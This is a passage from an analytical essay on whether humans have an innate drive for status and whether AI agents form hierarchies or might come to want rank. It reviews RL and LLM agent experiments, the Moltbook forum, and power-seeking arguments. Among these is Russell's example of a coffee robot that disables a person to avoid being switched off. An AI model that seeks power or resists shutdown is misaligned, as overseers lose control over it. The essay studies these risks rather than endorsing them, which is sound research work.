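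Experiments on rats offer some indirect support. Byrnes cites some in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. But he acknowledges that a simpler mechanism, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat, would explain these results. He knew of no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

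If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, people with more of one should tend to have more of the other, but the two seem to Byrnes to vary somewhat independently. He explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who reacts only to strong signals, such as direct eye contact, will mostly experience the reaction when others are thinking about her, so she will learn to want admiration more than to feel compassion. He therefore predicts that thrill-seekers and extraverts, who may have weaker arousal, are more driven by status relative to compassion. He hasn't tested this prediction, and without such tests the explanation could fit almost any combination of traits.

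### Rival explanations

Many psychologists treat the desire for status as basic. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and other fields, and concluded that it is. The review defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which covers prestige but not dominance. It found that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on their status. People also watch for changes in their status, prefer groups where it is higher and react strongly when it is threatened. The pattern held across cultures, genders, ages and personalities.

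One objection is that money and power only weakly predict happiness. Anderson and colleagues reply that neither is the same as status. A manager who got the job through a relative may have power but no respect, and rich people get no deference for their wealth from neighbors who are just as rich. They also argue that wanting status differs from wanting to belong, because a person can be well liked and still have low status.

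The review makes a strong case that the desire for status is widespread and important, but it provides weaker evidence about where that desire comes from. It gives two reasons to expect the desire: high status helped our ancestors reproduce, and it brings so many benefits today that people would learn to want it anyway. A motive can be fundamental in the review's sense even if the brain builds it from Approval Reward.

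Anderson and Hildreth report in *Striving for superiority* that people want more respect and deference than others get, not merely to be respected. This related finding is harder for Byrnes to explain, because Approval Reward depends on how someone feels about Maya, not on how that compares with their feelings about her colleague. It could still make her compete if admirers have limited attention, or if she has learned that people are most impressed by whoever is best. The desire for superiority would then be a learned strategy.

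The essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* makes the stronger claim that evolution connected motivation to a learned concept of status. Its main evidence is how well people pursue prestige in careers that didn't exist when humans evolved. They make plans that last decades and recognize what counts as prestigious, whether it is money or military success. A collection of simple reflexes seems unlikely to produce such consistent behavior.

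Byrnes replied that a boy may want to sit with the cool kids at lunch and dream at dinner of being a movie star without any concept that connects the two. A system deep in his brain could make both prospects appealing for the same reason. Similarly, a caveman could plan meals of meat and meals of vegetables without thinking of both as "eating". Byrnes has since argued that status itself is too abstract to be an innate goal. The examples in his reply show that people could have both desires without a shared concept, but not that they lack one.

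In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that the desire for status motivates much behavior that people explain in other ways. One of their examples is the Arabian babbler, a bird that fights for the chance to guard its group or push food down another babbler's throat. People at a restaurant may similarly fight over who pays. If generosity were only about helping, everyone should be happy to let someone else help. Simler and Hanson build on the biologist Robert Trivers's argument that people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others.

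Byrnes accepts that people compete to be generous, but he rejects the idea that they evolved an instinct for self-deception. He compares the cortex to a program that learns to recognize images from whatever photographs it receives. He argues that no gene could leave people confused only about their motives for laughing or giving, just as no change to the program's code could make it err only on the shape of Toyota Camry tires. The comparison is persuasive if the cortex does learn from scratch. But people may still often seek status without realizing it, and Byrnes thinks they enjoy imagined approval thousands of times a day without noticing.

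The simplest explanation requires no social drive. Status helps people get their way, including in what they eat, what work they do and whose company they keep, so it helps with nearly every other goal. A reader of *Evolution did a surprising good job* cites Jacob Cannell's proposal that status is a proxy for influence over the future. Any capable learner would then discover its value. This explains why people with very different interests all seek status, but it doesn't easily explain why some people keep wanting admiration when it can no longer do anything for them.

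### Where the explanations disagree

The theories are hard to tell apart in everyday life. Byrnes concedes that his account and one in which people always seek prestige predict more or less the same behavior. Another commenter on the essay complained that people can use status to explain any choice after the fact. If a man spends the evening with friends, one could say he is improving his standing among them, and if he works late, that he wants a promotion. A third replied that the idea still rules out a lot, since most things a person could do would bring no status.

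The predictions differ more in unusual cases:

| | Good conduct that nobody will discover | People with sociopathic traits | Anonymous online groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval Reward** | Continues, because imagined approval is rewarding | Care little about admiration for its own sake | Praise feels good even if nobody can trace it to its target |
| **Status as a basic motive, open or hidden** | Weakens as discovery becomes less likely | Still want status | People care how they rank in the group |
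| **Status as a useful means** | Stops once discovery is impossible | Seek whichever kind of rank is most useful | People care only if a reputation there is worth something |

Private virtue is only weak evidence for Approval Reward, because habit can also produce it. Byrnes points out that knowing a spider is locked in a sealed box doesn't immediately stop people from being nervous about sitting on the box. Similarly, a person who has learned in public that lying leads to trouble may feel uneasy about a lie nobody could detect. All three explanations therefore allow some private honesty for a while.

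A better test is someone who defends a principle for years despite expecting only scorn. Byrnes would say that such people imagine the approval of someone they admire, possibly a fictional character. But he isn't certain that this could last without any real approval. He has argued both sides, noting that people with unchecked power often behave worse.

Byrnes's theory can more easily explain why people with sociopathic traits would care little about approval than why they would seek dominance. He suggests that sociopaths have unusually low arousal. Since arousal multiplies the output of the circuit, they would feel little sympathy and have little desire for approval, while hunger and most other drives would be normal. This would explain why some of them readily appeal for pity, which most people find embarrassing. But the proposed drive to feel feared also depends on arousal, so it should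 be weak as well. For sociopaths to seek dominance and not approval, they would need either an unusually strong drive to feel feared or a desire for dominance as a means to other things they want.

People with psychopathic traits seem to seek dominance. Lobbestael and colleagues (2018) had people interact with a dominant interviewer. Most people become more submissive when someone else acts dominant, but participants who scored higher on the emotional and interpersonal side of psychopathy acted more dominant. Palmen, Kolthoff and Derksen suggest in *The need for domination in psychopathic leadership* that such people seek powerful positions because they need to control others. They also say that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to this motive, so it is still mostly a hypothesis.

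The evidence on approval is less favorable to Byrnes. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025) surveyed 591 people in two studies about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After adjusting each desire for the other, the studies found that people who scored high on these traits generally wanted to be respected and admired but generally didn't want to be liked and accepted. The desire for status was associated with boldness and antagonism, but mostly not with impulsiveness.

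Approval Reward is supposed to make people want to be both liked and admired, so it is a problem for the theory if people can want one without the other. The result fits better with Anderson and colleagues' distinction between status and belonging. It also fits the idea that people want status as a means to other ends, since a manipulative person can do more with admirers than with friends. But the first study recruited ordinary American adults online, and few of them are likely to have been sociopaths in Byrnes's sense. People with severely reduced arousal might answer differently.

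People in online groups want admiration even from others whose faces they never see. Byrnes can explain this, because predictors could learn to treat an upvote as a sign that somebody is pleased with the writer. A commenter on *Evolution did a surprising good job* suggested that arguing on internet forums, or playing the hero in a computer game, might be a misfiring of the status motive. But on most forums, usernames last for years and a good reputation brings influence, so a person who values status only as a means to other things would seek it there too. A forum that deletes every name at the end of each conversation would be a better test. Writers who still polished their jokes there couldn't be building a reputation, though they might be acting out of habit.

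### Findings that would separate the views

The most direct test would be to find the circuit. Byrnes suggests starting with the brainstem cells that detect faces or other signs of another animal, tracing where they send signals, and testing each target in turn. If his account is right, switching off the circuit should reduce both compassion and the desire for admiration. If an animal lost its concern for others but still worked for their approval, that would be strong evidence against his account. Mice may not be suitable because they show little that resembles prestige, and the experiment would be unethical in people. Patients with damage to small parts of the hypothalamus might provide a rough substitute.

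The question can also be tested without brain surgery. Researchers could have an expert privately score volunteers' work on a fixed scale, then vary only what each volunteer learns about the others' scores. If people want only approval, a score of 8 out of 10 should feel about equally good whether the others got 6 or 9. If they want to be superior, it should feel much worse when the others got 9. The volunteers should never meet again, so that a high rank can't benefit them later.

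To test whether people want status only for its benefits, researchers could follow people whose rank has permanently stopped bringing any, such as the officers of a club that has lost its money and influence. Their interest in rank should fade over months if benefits were all they wanted, and persist if an innate reward supports it. Researchers could also offer people diagnosed with psychopathy a choice between money, a stranger's admiration and a stranger's submission, with no further contact afterwards. If they gave up money for submission but not for admiration, that would support a separate drive to feel feared, and Byrnes would have to explain why low arousal hadn't weakened that drive.

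## Do artificial agents already form hierarchies?

Programmers write an artificial agent's reward function, so they know whether it contains anything about rank, whereas biologists have to infer from an animal's behavior and brain activity whether rank itself is rewarding. Programmers can also restart the same group hundreds of times and see whether the same agent always ends up on top.

Artificial agents do form hierarchies. There is good evidence that these hierarchies can come from conventions or from imitating human writing, but no clear evidence that any agent wants rank for its own sake.

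### The Chicken Coop experiment

Rachum and colleagues called their group version of Chicken "Chicken Coop". Each of the six agents had its own neural network, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saw only a number identifying its opponent.

The researchers trained 300 of these groups separately, and all of them settled into a stable hierarchy. The 15 pairs in each group can form 2^15, or 32,768, patterns of who dominates whom. Only 720 of these rank the agents in a straight line from top to bottom. If each pair's roles had been random, about 2 percent of groups would have formed a straight line. But of the 248 different patterns that appeared, 231 were straight lines. A likely reason is that each agent uses one network for all five opponents, so learning to play hawk against one makes it a little more likely to play hawk against the others. This would resemble the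 winner effect in animals.

Chance seems to have determined which agent ranked highest. If all 720 linear rankings were equally likely, 300 groups should produce about 245 different ones, close to the 248 patterns that appeared.

Once a hierarchy had formed, the agents enforced it. A subordinate that plays hawk against a committed superior loses 10 points instead of 2, and the superior loses 10 instead of gaining 5. The superior plays hawk because that has usually worked, not to punish the subordinate, since both agents choose at the same moment. Every agent except the lowest enforces the order this way against those below it.

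To see whether a hierarchy could outlast its members, the researchers put as many as four trained agents into a new group and filled the other places with untrained newcomers. They looked only at the relationships between newcomers. With two trained agents and four newcomers, a median of 80 percent of these relationships matched the old hierarchy, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

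The trained agents took no part in contests between newcomers, but they could influence them indirectly. Suppose the trained agents had ranked second and fifth in their old group. They yield to the newcomer with the old leader's number, so it learns to play hawk against both of them. The newcomer with the lowest agent's number learns to yield to both. When these two newcomers meet, each follows the habit it learned, which reproduces the old order. Two newcomers get no such guidance if neither trained agent ranked between their positions, which is true of half of newcomer pairs on average. This explanation therefore predicts a match of about 75 percent, close to the experimental result.

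The hierarchies depended on agents being able to tell their opponents apart. In another set of runs, the researchers replaced the opponent's number with a random one in anywhere from none to all of the rounds. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships were. An agent that can't tell its superiors from its subordinates can't yield to the former and challenge the latter.

All these results are consistent with agents following a convention. They can't show that the agents want rank, because higher rank always brought more points. In a straight-line hierarchy, the top agent earns an average of 5 points per round, the bottom agent loses 2, and each step up adds 1.4 points. An agent that cared only about points would make the same choices as one that also cared about rank. Rachum and colleagues suggest giving high rank disadvantages, as it often has in nature, which would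 start to separate the desire for rank from the desire for points.

The hierarchies also resembled those of animals. In groups of 12 agents, as in groups of 12 male mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a loop. The researchers chose the learning rate that gave the closest match, which weakens the resemblance as evidence. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents settled into a rank for a while and then moved to another.

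Chicken Coop, an early result from 2024, used one learning algorithm and a game with only two choices. A later study, *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025), used reinforcement learning to train agents to push a box together. It treated hierarchy as a pattern of who responds to whom, measured by how much each agent's actions depended on the states of the others. The agents shared one goal and had no prize to compete for, so the study extends the idea of hierarchy to cooperation but provides little evidence about dominance.

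### Senior experts and junior trainees

Barkett tested whether language models reproduce human patterns of deference by adapting a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues. Berger's team led US Air Force enlisted men to believe that a partner had a different military rank. The men judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, saw the partner's answer, and could change their own. Their beliefs about rank affected how often they deferred, even though rank was irrelevant to the task.

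Barkett replaced the men with language models and the rectangles with movie reviews. Two models each rated how positive a review was, from 0 to 1. Each then learned about its partner, saw the partner's rating and gave a final rating. Barkett counted any move of more than 0.01 toward the partner's rating as deference. For example, a model that started at 0.70 and saw its partner's 0.40 would have deferred if it ended at 0.65. Each trial used fresh copies of the models, with no memory of earlier trials.

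The models' instructions assigned their status. They called one model a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, and stated whose judgment took precedence. Each condition had about 500 trials:

| Pair | Assigned status | GPT-4.1 nano deferred | Partner deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First copy senior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
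| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 nano senior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo senior | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 76% | 75% |

The labels alone created a gap of 35 percentage points between identical models. This is strong evidence that assigned status can change how a model treats a disagreement. But in a pilot study that described only the partners' credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant. Barkett concludes that the models were mainly following instructions about whose opinion to weigh more heavily, rather than responding to social signals as people do.

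Assigned status had much less effect when Barkett made the weaker model the senior partner. GPT-3.5 Turbo still deferred in 74 percent of trials in that role, and the stronger model deferred in 77 percent. Barkett takes this to mean that differences in ability override assigned status, perhaps because the models have some implicit sense of which is more capable.

The other rows of the table make that explanation doubtful. If the models recognized the difference in ability, the weaker one should have deferred more when their status was equal, but the two deferred almost equally often. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 74 to 78 percent of trials whatever its status, so it may have ignored the labels. Deference may have been so much higher in mixed pairs because two copies of the same model probably give the same rating fairly often, which leaves nothing to defer to. The safest conclusion is that the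 labels failed to put the weaker model on top, and the experiment doesn't show why.

The labels had their largest effect on the stronger model when it was told it was senior. Its deference fell from 76 to 37 percent, although the label gave it no new information about the review. In a real team of agents, this could make a leader ignore useful corrections. This effect still isn't a desire for rank, because the models could not gain or lose status and had nothing to gain from it.

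### Superiors and subordinates in conversation

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) studied longer exchanges, of up to 10 to 15 turns. They gave agents 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef, along with short character descriptions. They used six language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and GPT.

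In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members do. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Words like "I" and "my" made up 1.7 percent of what superiors said and 2.3 percent of what subordinates said, while words like "we" and "our" made up 3.7 percent for superiors and 2.9 percent for subordinates. GPT-5 showed a similar difference and the two Llama models a smaller one, but the Qwen and Phi models showed none.

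People of lower status also tend to adapt their style to the person they're talking to. The researchers looked for this in eight types of common words, such as articles and prepositions. Apart from the GPT models, agents moved toward their partner's style on an average of six or seven types. The paper found no statistically significant difference between how much subordinates and superiors adapted, although Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that subordinates adapted more.

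In the persuasion experiment, one agent tried to change the other's mind, acting as either the superior or the subordinate. Superiors succeeded more often in all six models. With Qwen, they succeeded in 30.9 percent of conversations, compared with 25.0 percent for subordinates. With GPT-5, the figures were 18.2 and 15.7 percent. The gap was 6.1 points in the smaller Llama model but only 1.6 in the larger one. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and human reviewers agreed with about 80 percent of the judgments they checked. That is accurate enough to make the overall pattern credible, but a difference of two or three points in a single model is less reliable.

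Subordinates were also a few percentage points more likely than superiors to comply with requests they should have refused. Larger models generally complied less often.

Imitation explains these results well. Vijjini and colleagues compared versions of the same models after different stages of fine-tuning and found that most effects changed little. They conclude that the effects of status on persuasion and compliance come mainly from the initial training on text and from the conversation. Vijjini told Science News that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation."

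Instructions could also suppress the effects in some models. When the researchers told GPT-5 agents to show no authority bias, superiors persuaded them only 1.8 percent of the time and subordinates 1.6 percent. The agents had become almost impossible for anyone to persuade, so the nearly equal rates are not evidence that they judged a boss's and a trainee's arguments on their merits.

The experiments mostly measured whether agents deferred to superiors, not whether they wanted higher rank themselves. A teacher agent that wanted higher rank might try to take over the principal's decisions or ask for a promotion. Even then, it might be copying the ambitious teachers in human writing.

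### Groups that interact for longer

Ranks can also emerge when nobody assigns them. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the rest had no relatives. Each round, the agents proposed how to divide the work, chose their own tasks, and shared what they had produced. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals.

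Agents that made more proposals had more authority, while talking more or being better off had no robust effect. The link between proposals and authority may partly reflect how authority was measured. If the measure counts adopted proposals, an agent that makes more proposals will usually score higher even if each one is no more convincing than other agents' proposals.

The design also had each agent score the others' behavior after each round on five scales, including how much status the behavior conferred on others and how strongly it asserted power. Ji and colleagues report that the village's social patterns depended on this design. The study shows that agents built to notice status can develop unequal influence without an appointed leader, but it doesn't show that agents would start noticing status on their own.

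In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), language-model agents played repeated rounds of Avalon, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents that could remember past games developed reputations and used them to form coalitions. Reputation in Avalon helps a player win, so an agent could cultivate it without valuing the others' opinions for their own sake. The agents could also have drawn on the many human discussions of strategy in such games.

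Most studies of artificial societies analyze a single run, which makes it hard to know whether a leader emerged for a reason or by luck. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same world of 50 agents ten times. The agents had fixed characters and growing memories, and could message one another freely with no assigned goal. In every run, they began by contacting many others and ended up talking mainly in a few lasting pairs. Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as expected by chance.

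The main findings concern friendship-like ties, but the method would also suit a study of rank. If the same agents rose to the top in every run, the reason would probably be their characters, while early luck would better explain different agents rising each time, as in Chicken Coop. Results from one model may not apply to others, because Alisch and colleagues found clear evidence that the same pairs re-formed in only one of the combinations of model and characters they tested.

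The researchers also swapped memories and character descriptions between an agent with a strongly authoritarian character and 20 ordinary ones. Swapping either one moved an agent's personality test results about 60 percent of the way toward the other agent's. If an agent in such a group sought dominance, the tendency might lie in its memories or character description rather than in the underlying model. Copying the file that contains them could then pass the tendency on to another agent.

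Language-model agents can also form conventions. Alisch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ashery and others in which populations of agents converged on shared names for things. No name was better than another, so the agents only needed to agree. A rule about whom to defer to could spread in the same way, but unlike a shared name, it could leave some agents worse off than others.

### Do agents on Moltbook have status?

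Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had far more participants than any laboratory experiment. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the platform gives each agent a reputation score called karma and displays a leaderboard based on it. The ranking therefore comes from the site's designers.

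*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the first 12 days and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts written but 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1 percent of accounts received 97 percent of upvotes. Attention also went mostly one way, since only about 1 percent of the links from commenters to authors ran in both directions.

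The earliest quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter. Early popularity may have brought more attention, as it often does among people. But the early accounts also had more time to collect votes, faced less competition and may have had more skilled operators. Price and colleagues say that their data can't separate these explanations.

Other measures show a less extreme pattern. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and number of followers, so karma accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in follower counts. The paper treats karma as a sign of trust between agents, but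 a single viral post could bring an agent both karma and followers.

Upvotes on Moltbook are also a poor measure of admiration. One post received 886,840 upvotes, but Price and colleagues found only 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented. Most of those votes must have come from accounts that the researchers never saw post or comment, or from a fault in the voting or counting. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that nearly one in seven agents belonged to a coordinated campaign, and concluded that high scores did not reflect real consensus.

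A hierarchy also requires positions that last. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ranked agents on Moltbook by influence each day and found that the most influential ones kept changing. They also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts, which disagreed with one another. Moltbook seems to have had some agents who drew far more attention than others on a given day, but no stable ranking.

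If agents wanted admiration, they should learn to write what others like. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing each agent's most and least popular posts with what it wrote next. Its later posts moved no closer to the popular ones than expected by chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the scores at random. But *MoltNet* (2026), which covered 148,000 agents, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, especially if they were already popular.

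These findings are compatible, because an agent can post more without changing what it writes about. We would expect the increase if upvotes were rewarding, but there are simpler explanations. A popular post attracts replies, which could prompt the agent to become active again, or a pleased owner could tell it to keep going. That the content didn't change is some evidence against a strong desire for approval, though it could also mean that the agents had no good way to learn from their scores.

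It is also unclear whether agents or people were making the decisions. Price and colleagues cite a security problem that suggested the site barely checked which of the two controlled its accounts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that public posts can't show how far an agent acted on its own decisions rather than a user's instructions. An agent that seeks karma because its owner asked it to is pursuing someone else's status, and one that boasts unprompted may be imitating the human forums in its training data.

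### Why none of these results reveals a desire for rank

An experiment can reveal a status motive only if it lets agents choose between rank and other rewards. None of these experiments offered a clean choice. Chicken Coop agents could gain points only by rising in rank, Avalon players needed their reputations to win, and the agents cast as juniors could not be promoted. On Moltbook, an agent could spend its time seeking karma, but researchers couldn't see what it gave up by doing so or what its owner had asked for.

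If a language model gave up half its points to keep the title of team leader, that wouldn't be enough to show that it values status for its own sake. The same choice would be stronger evidence in an agent that had never seen human writing. Novels, biographies and office gossip are full of people who make sacrifices for a title, so a language model could be imitating them, just as it could imitate deference.

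Agents trained from scratch avoid this problem because they have no human text to copy. But the only information about rank that agents in Chicken Coop had was their own results against each opponent, and the game was too simple to require any idea of their overall position. A convincing experiment would need agents that can represent their own standing but haven't learned from people how to feel about it.

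Evidence that agents don't want rank has the same limits. If a Chicken Coop agent found winning rewarding in itself, it would still yield to its superiors to avoid harmful fights, so its behavior could look identical to that of an agent without this drive.

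## Would brain-inspired AIs raised in groups come to want status?

Intelligence may have nothing to do with wanting status. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Intelligence and the drive to dominate seem linked to us because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social dominance and, with it, reproductive success. AI never went through natural selection, so on this view it will serve whatever goals people give it.

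Zador and LeCun's best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accused people who fear an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why they never imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

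The central claim, that intelligence doesn't require a desire for rank, is right. A chess program can beat every human without wanting to outrank any of them. But the elephants are better evidence of what rank brings than of what hormones do, and the large trial by Dreber and colleagues found no sign that a dose of testosterone made men more competitive. Pinker's criticism also addresses only dominance. Anderson and colleagues found that women as well as men want respect and admiration, so an AI that developed along female lines could still want prestige. And it is little reassurance that AI didn't evolve if its designers copy drives that evolved in humans and other animals.

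### Power as a means

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Zador and LeCun that an AI can seek power without having a drive for it. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1 percent chance that the person switches the robot off first. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button, so it presses the button.

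Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. LeCun said only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, such as maximizing clicks on social media. His example shows that power-seeking can follow from a harmless goal, but not how often this would happen.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considered an agent with randomly generated goals and found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of two options gives it more power. For example, a laboratory is more useful than a sales team to an agent that wants to find a cure, but not to one that wants customers. We can predict an agent's choices more reliably when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute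 power.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Rank is a kind of power, so Russell's argument gives good reason to expect capable agents to seek it wherever it brings resources or cooperation. It doesn't show that they would want rank for its own sake. LeCun remarked that the coffee-fetching robot in Russell's example loses its interest in self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee. Similarly, an agent that wants rank only because it brings 6 extra points should give up no more than 6 points for it, and none once the benefit ends. An agent with a status motive would still give up points for rank after the benefit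 had ended.

AIs could come to want rank for its own sake if designers copied human social rewards, if the AIs learned to value whatever predicts reward, if they took on human goals, or if developers selected the ones that outdid the others. Learning seems the most likely way for AIs to start seeking rank, but a copied human reward seems the most likely reason for them to keep wanting it after it has become useless.

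### Designers might copy human social rewards

Some designs for artificial minds include a desire for rank. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes a computational framework based on the brain and lists dominance and status as possible primary values. Clarion, a software model of how the parts of a mind work together, has built-in drives that include achievement, power and deference. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) proposes combining Clarion with language models to give them humanlike motivation. These lists describe what people want, but they don't show that a mind needs such drives to be intelligent.

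A team at Google DeepMind has trained agents with a built-in reward for reputation. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, used a game called Clean Up, in which five agents earn points by collecting apples. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and an agent can't clean the river and pick apples at the same time. Agents that care only about their own apples usually fail to cooperate. The researchers therefore added a second reward:

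added reward = −α × (cleaning below the group average) − β × (cleaning above the group average)

An agent loses α points for each unit it cleans below the average and β points for each unit above it, where α is between 2.4 and 3.0 and β is between 0.16 and 0.20. At the midpoints of those ranges, an agent that cleans 2 units less than average loses 5.4 points, and one that cleans 2 units more loses 0.36.

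Groups of agents cleaned more and collected more apples when they could see how much each member had contributed than when the researchers scrambled this information. Human players also cooperated more when they could identify one another. In both cases, groups took turns cleaning.

The formula slightly penalizes an agent for having an above-average reputation, although the paper describes the agents as preferring a higher reputation than others in their group. The agents therefore have a reason to avoid looking worse than their peers, but no reason to look better. This makes the experiment weak evidence about a desire for superiority. It is better evidence that designers can copy the human aversion to ranking below others without the desire to rank above them, at least when they also specify which behavior earns a good reputation.

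Byrnes is exploring whether modified versions of the human rewards for sympathy and approval could make a brain-like AI kind. He would leave out spite, perhaps by having the AI treat everyone as a friend, and he would rather leave out status-seeking too. But in his theory, the desire for prestige comes from Approval Reward, which also makes people take pride in being honest and helpful. A designer who copied this reward to give an AI that pride might also give it the desire for status.

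LeCun also proposes hard-coding empathy and subservience to humans as an AI equivalent of animal instincts, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Subservience concerns rank, but it would fix the AI's place below people and give it no reason to seek higher status.

### Rank might become valuable by predicting reward

An agent can also come to want rank without any built-in reward for it. Suppose high rank brings an average reward of 8 and low rank brings 2. An agent that has experienced both will value high rank 6 points more. Then suppose rank stops paying, so that both positions bring 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each encounter closes a tenth of the distance between the agent's estimate and the new reward. After n encounters in each position, the gap is:

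gap = 6 × 0.9ⁿ

| Encounters in each position | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap | 6 | 3.54 | 2.09 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Under this rule, a learned desire for rank fades fairly quickly, but only if the agent keeps experiencing both positions, and a successful agent may not. If it spends 20 encounters at the top and none at the bottom, its estimate for high rank falls from 8 to about 5.4 while its estimate for low rank stays at 2. Because of the remaining gap of about 3.4, the agent will keep fighting to avoid low rank, even though low rank is now just as good. An agent stuck at the bottom overvalues high rank instead, because it still expects the top to bring 8. If training ended at that point, neither agent could correct its mistake.

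Habit could also keep agents competing. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) notes that after long practice, habits often stop responding to changes in the value of their results. But a habit isn't quite a motive, because an agent with a habit of pushing past others might keep pushing but wouldn't look for a new way to gain rank.

Some evidence suggests that artificial agents keep old goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Most had a second stage of training, usually with a different target. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Agents still favored the colors and shapes of their first target, even when the second stage had not rewarded those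 features.

This shows that a learned value can outlast the training that produced it, but not that it can survive repeated disappointment. The second-stage mazes contained only the new target, so the agents never had the chance to reach the old one and find it worthless, much like the agent that never leaves the top.

Repeated pursuit might also make a goal more attractive. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that people who repeatedly used the same neutral images as goals came to prefer them to other images, and that this preference grew over time. An agent that spends years pursuing rank might develop a similar liking for it.

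The closest precedent for pursuing a means that is no longer useful comes from a game of keys and chests in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

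Thorstad argues that a more capable system, trained on a much wider range of situations, is less likely to make this mistake. He suggested to the language model GPT-4o a strategy of collecting keys and ignoring chests, and it replied that this would be counterproductive. That is weak evidence about motives, because people can explain that a title is meaningless and still want it. But he is probably right that varied experience helps. An AI that had belonged to some groups where rank brought benefits and others where it didn't would have more chance to learn the difference, so the danger is greater for AIs whose every group rewards rank.

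### Agents might learn ambition from people

Brain-inspired AIs would probably learn from people as well as from each other. If they only copied human behavior, they might show deference or ambition without wanting rank, as language models seem to do. They could actually come to want status if they tried to infer what people want and got it slightly wrong.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods for learning a reward function from people's choices can't tell these cases apart, so they tend to treat useful things as rewarding in themselves. Similarly, if Alice seeks a promotion because it will let her fund a cure, an AI may learn to treat the promotion itself as the reward.

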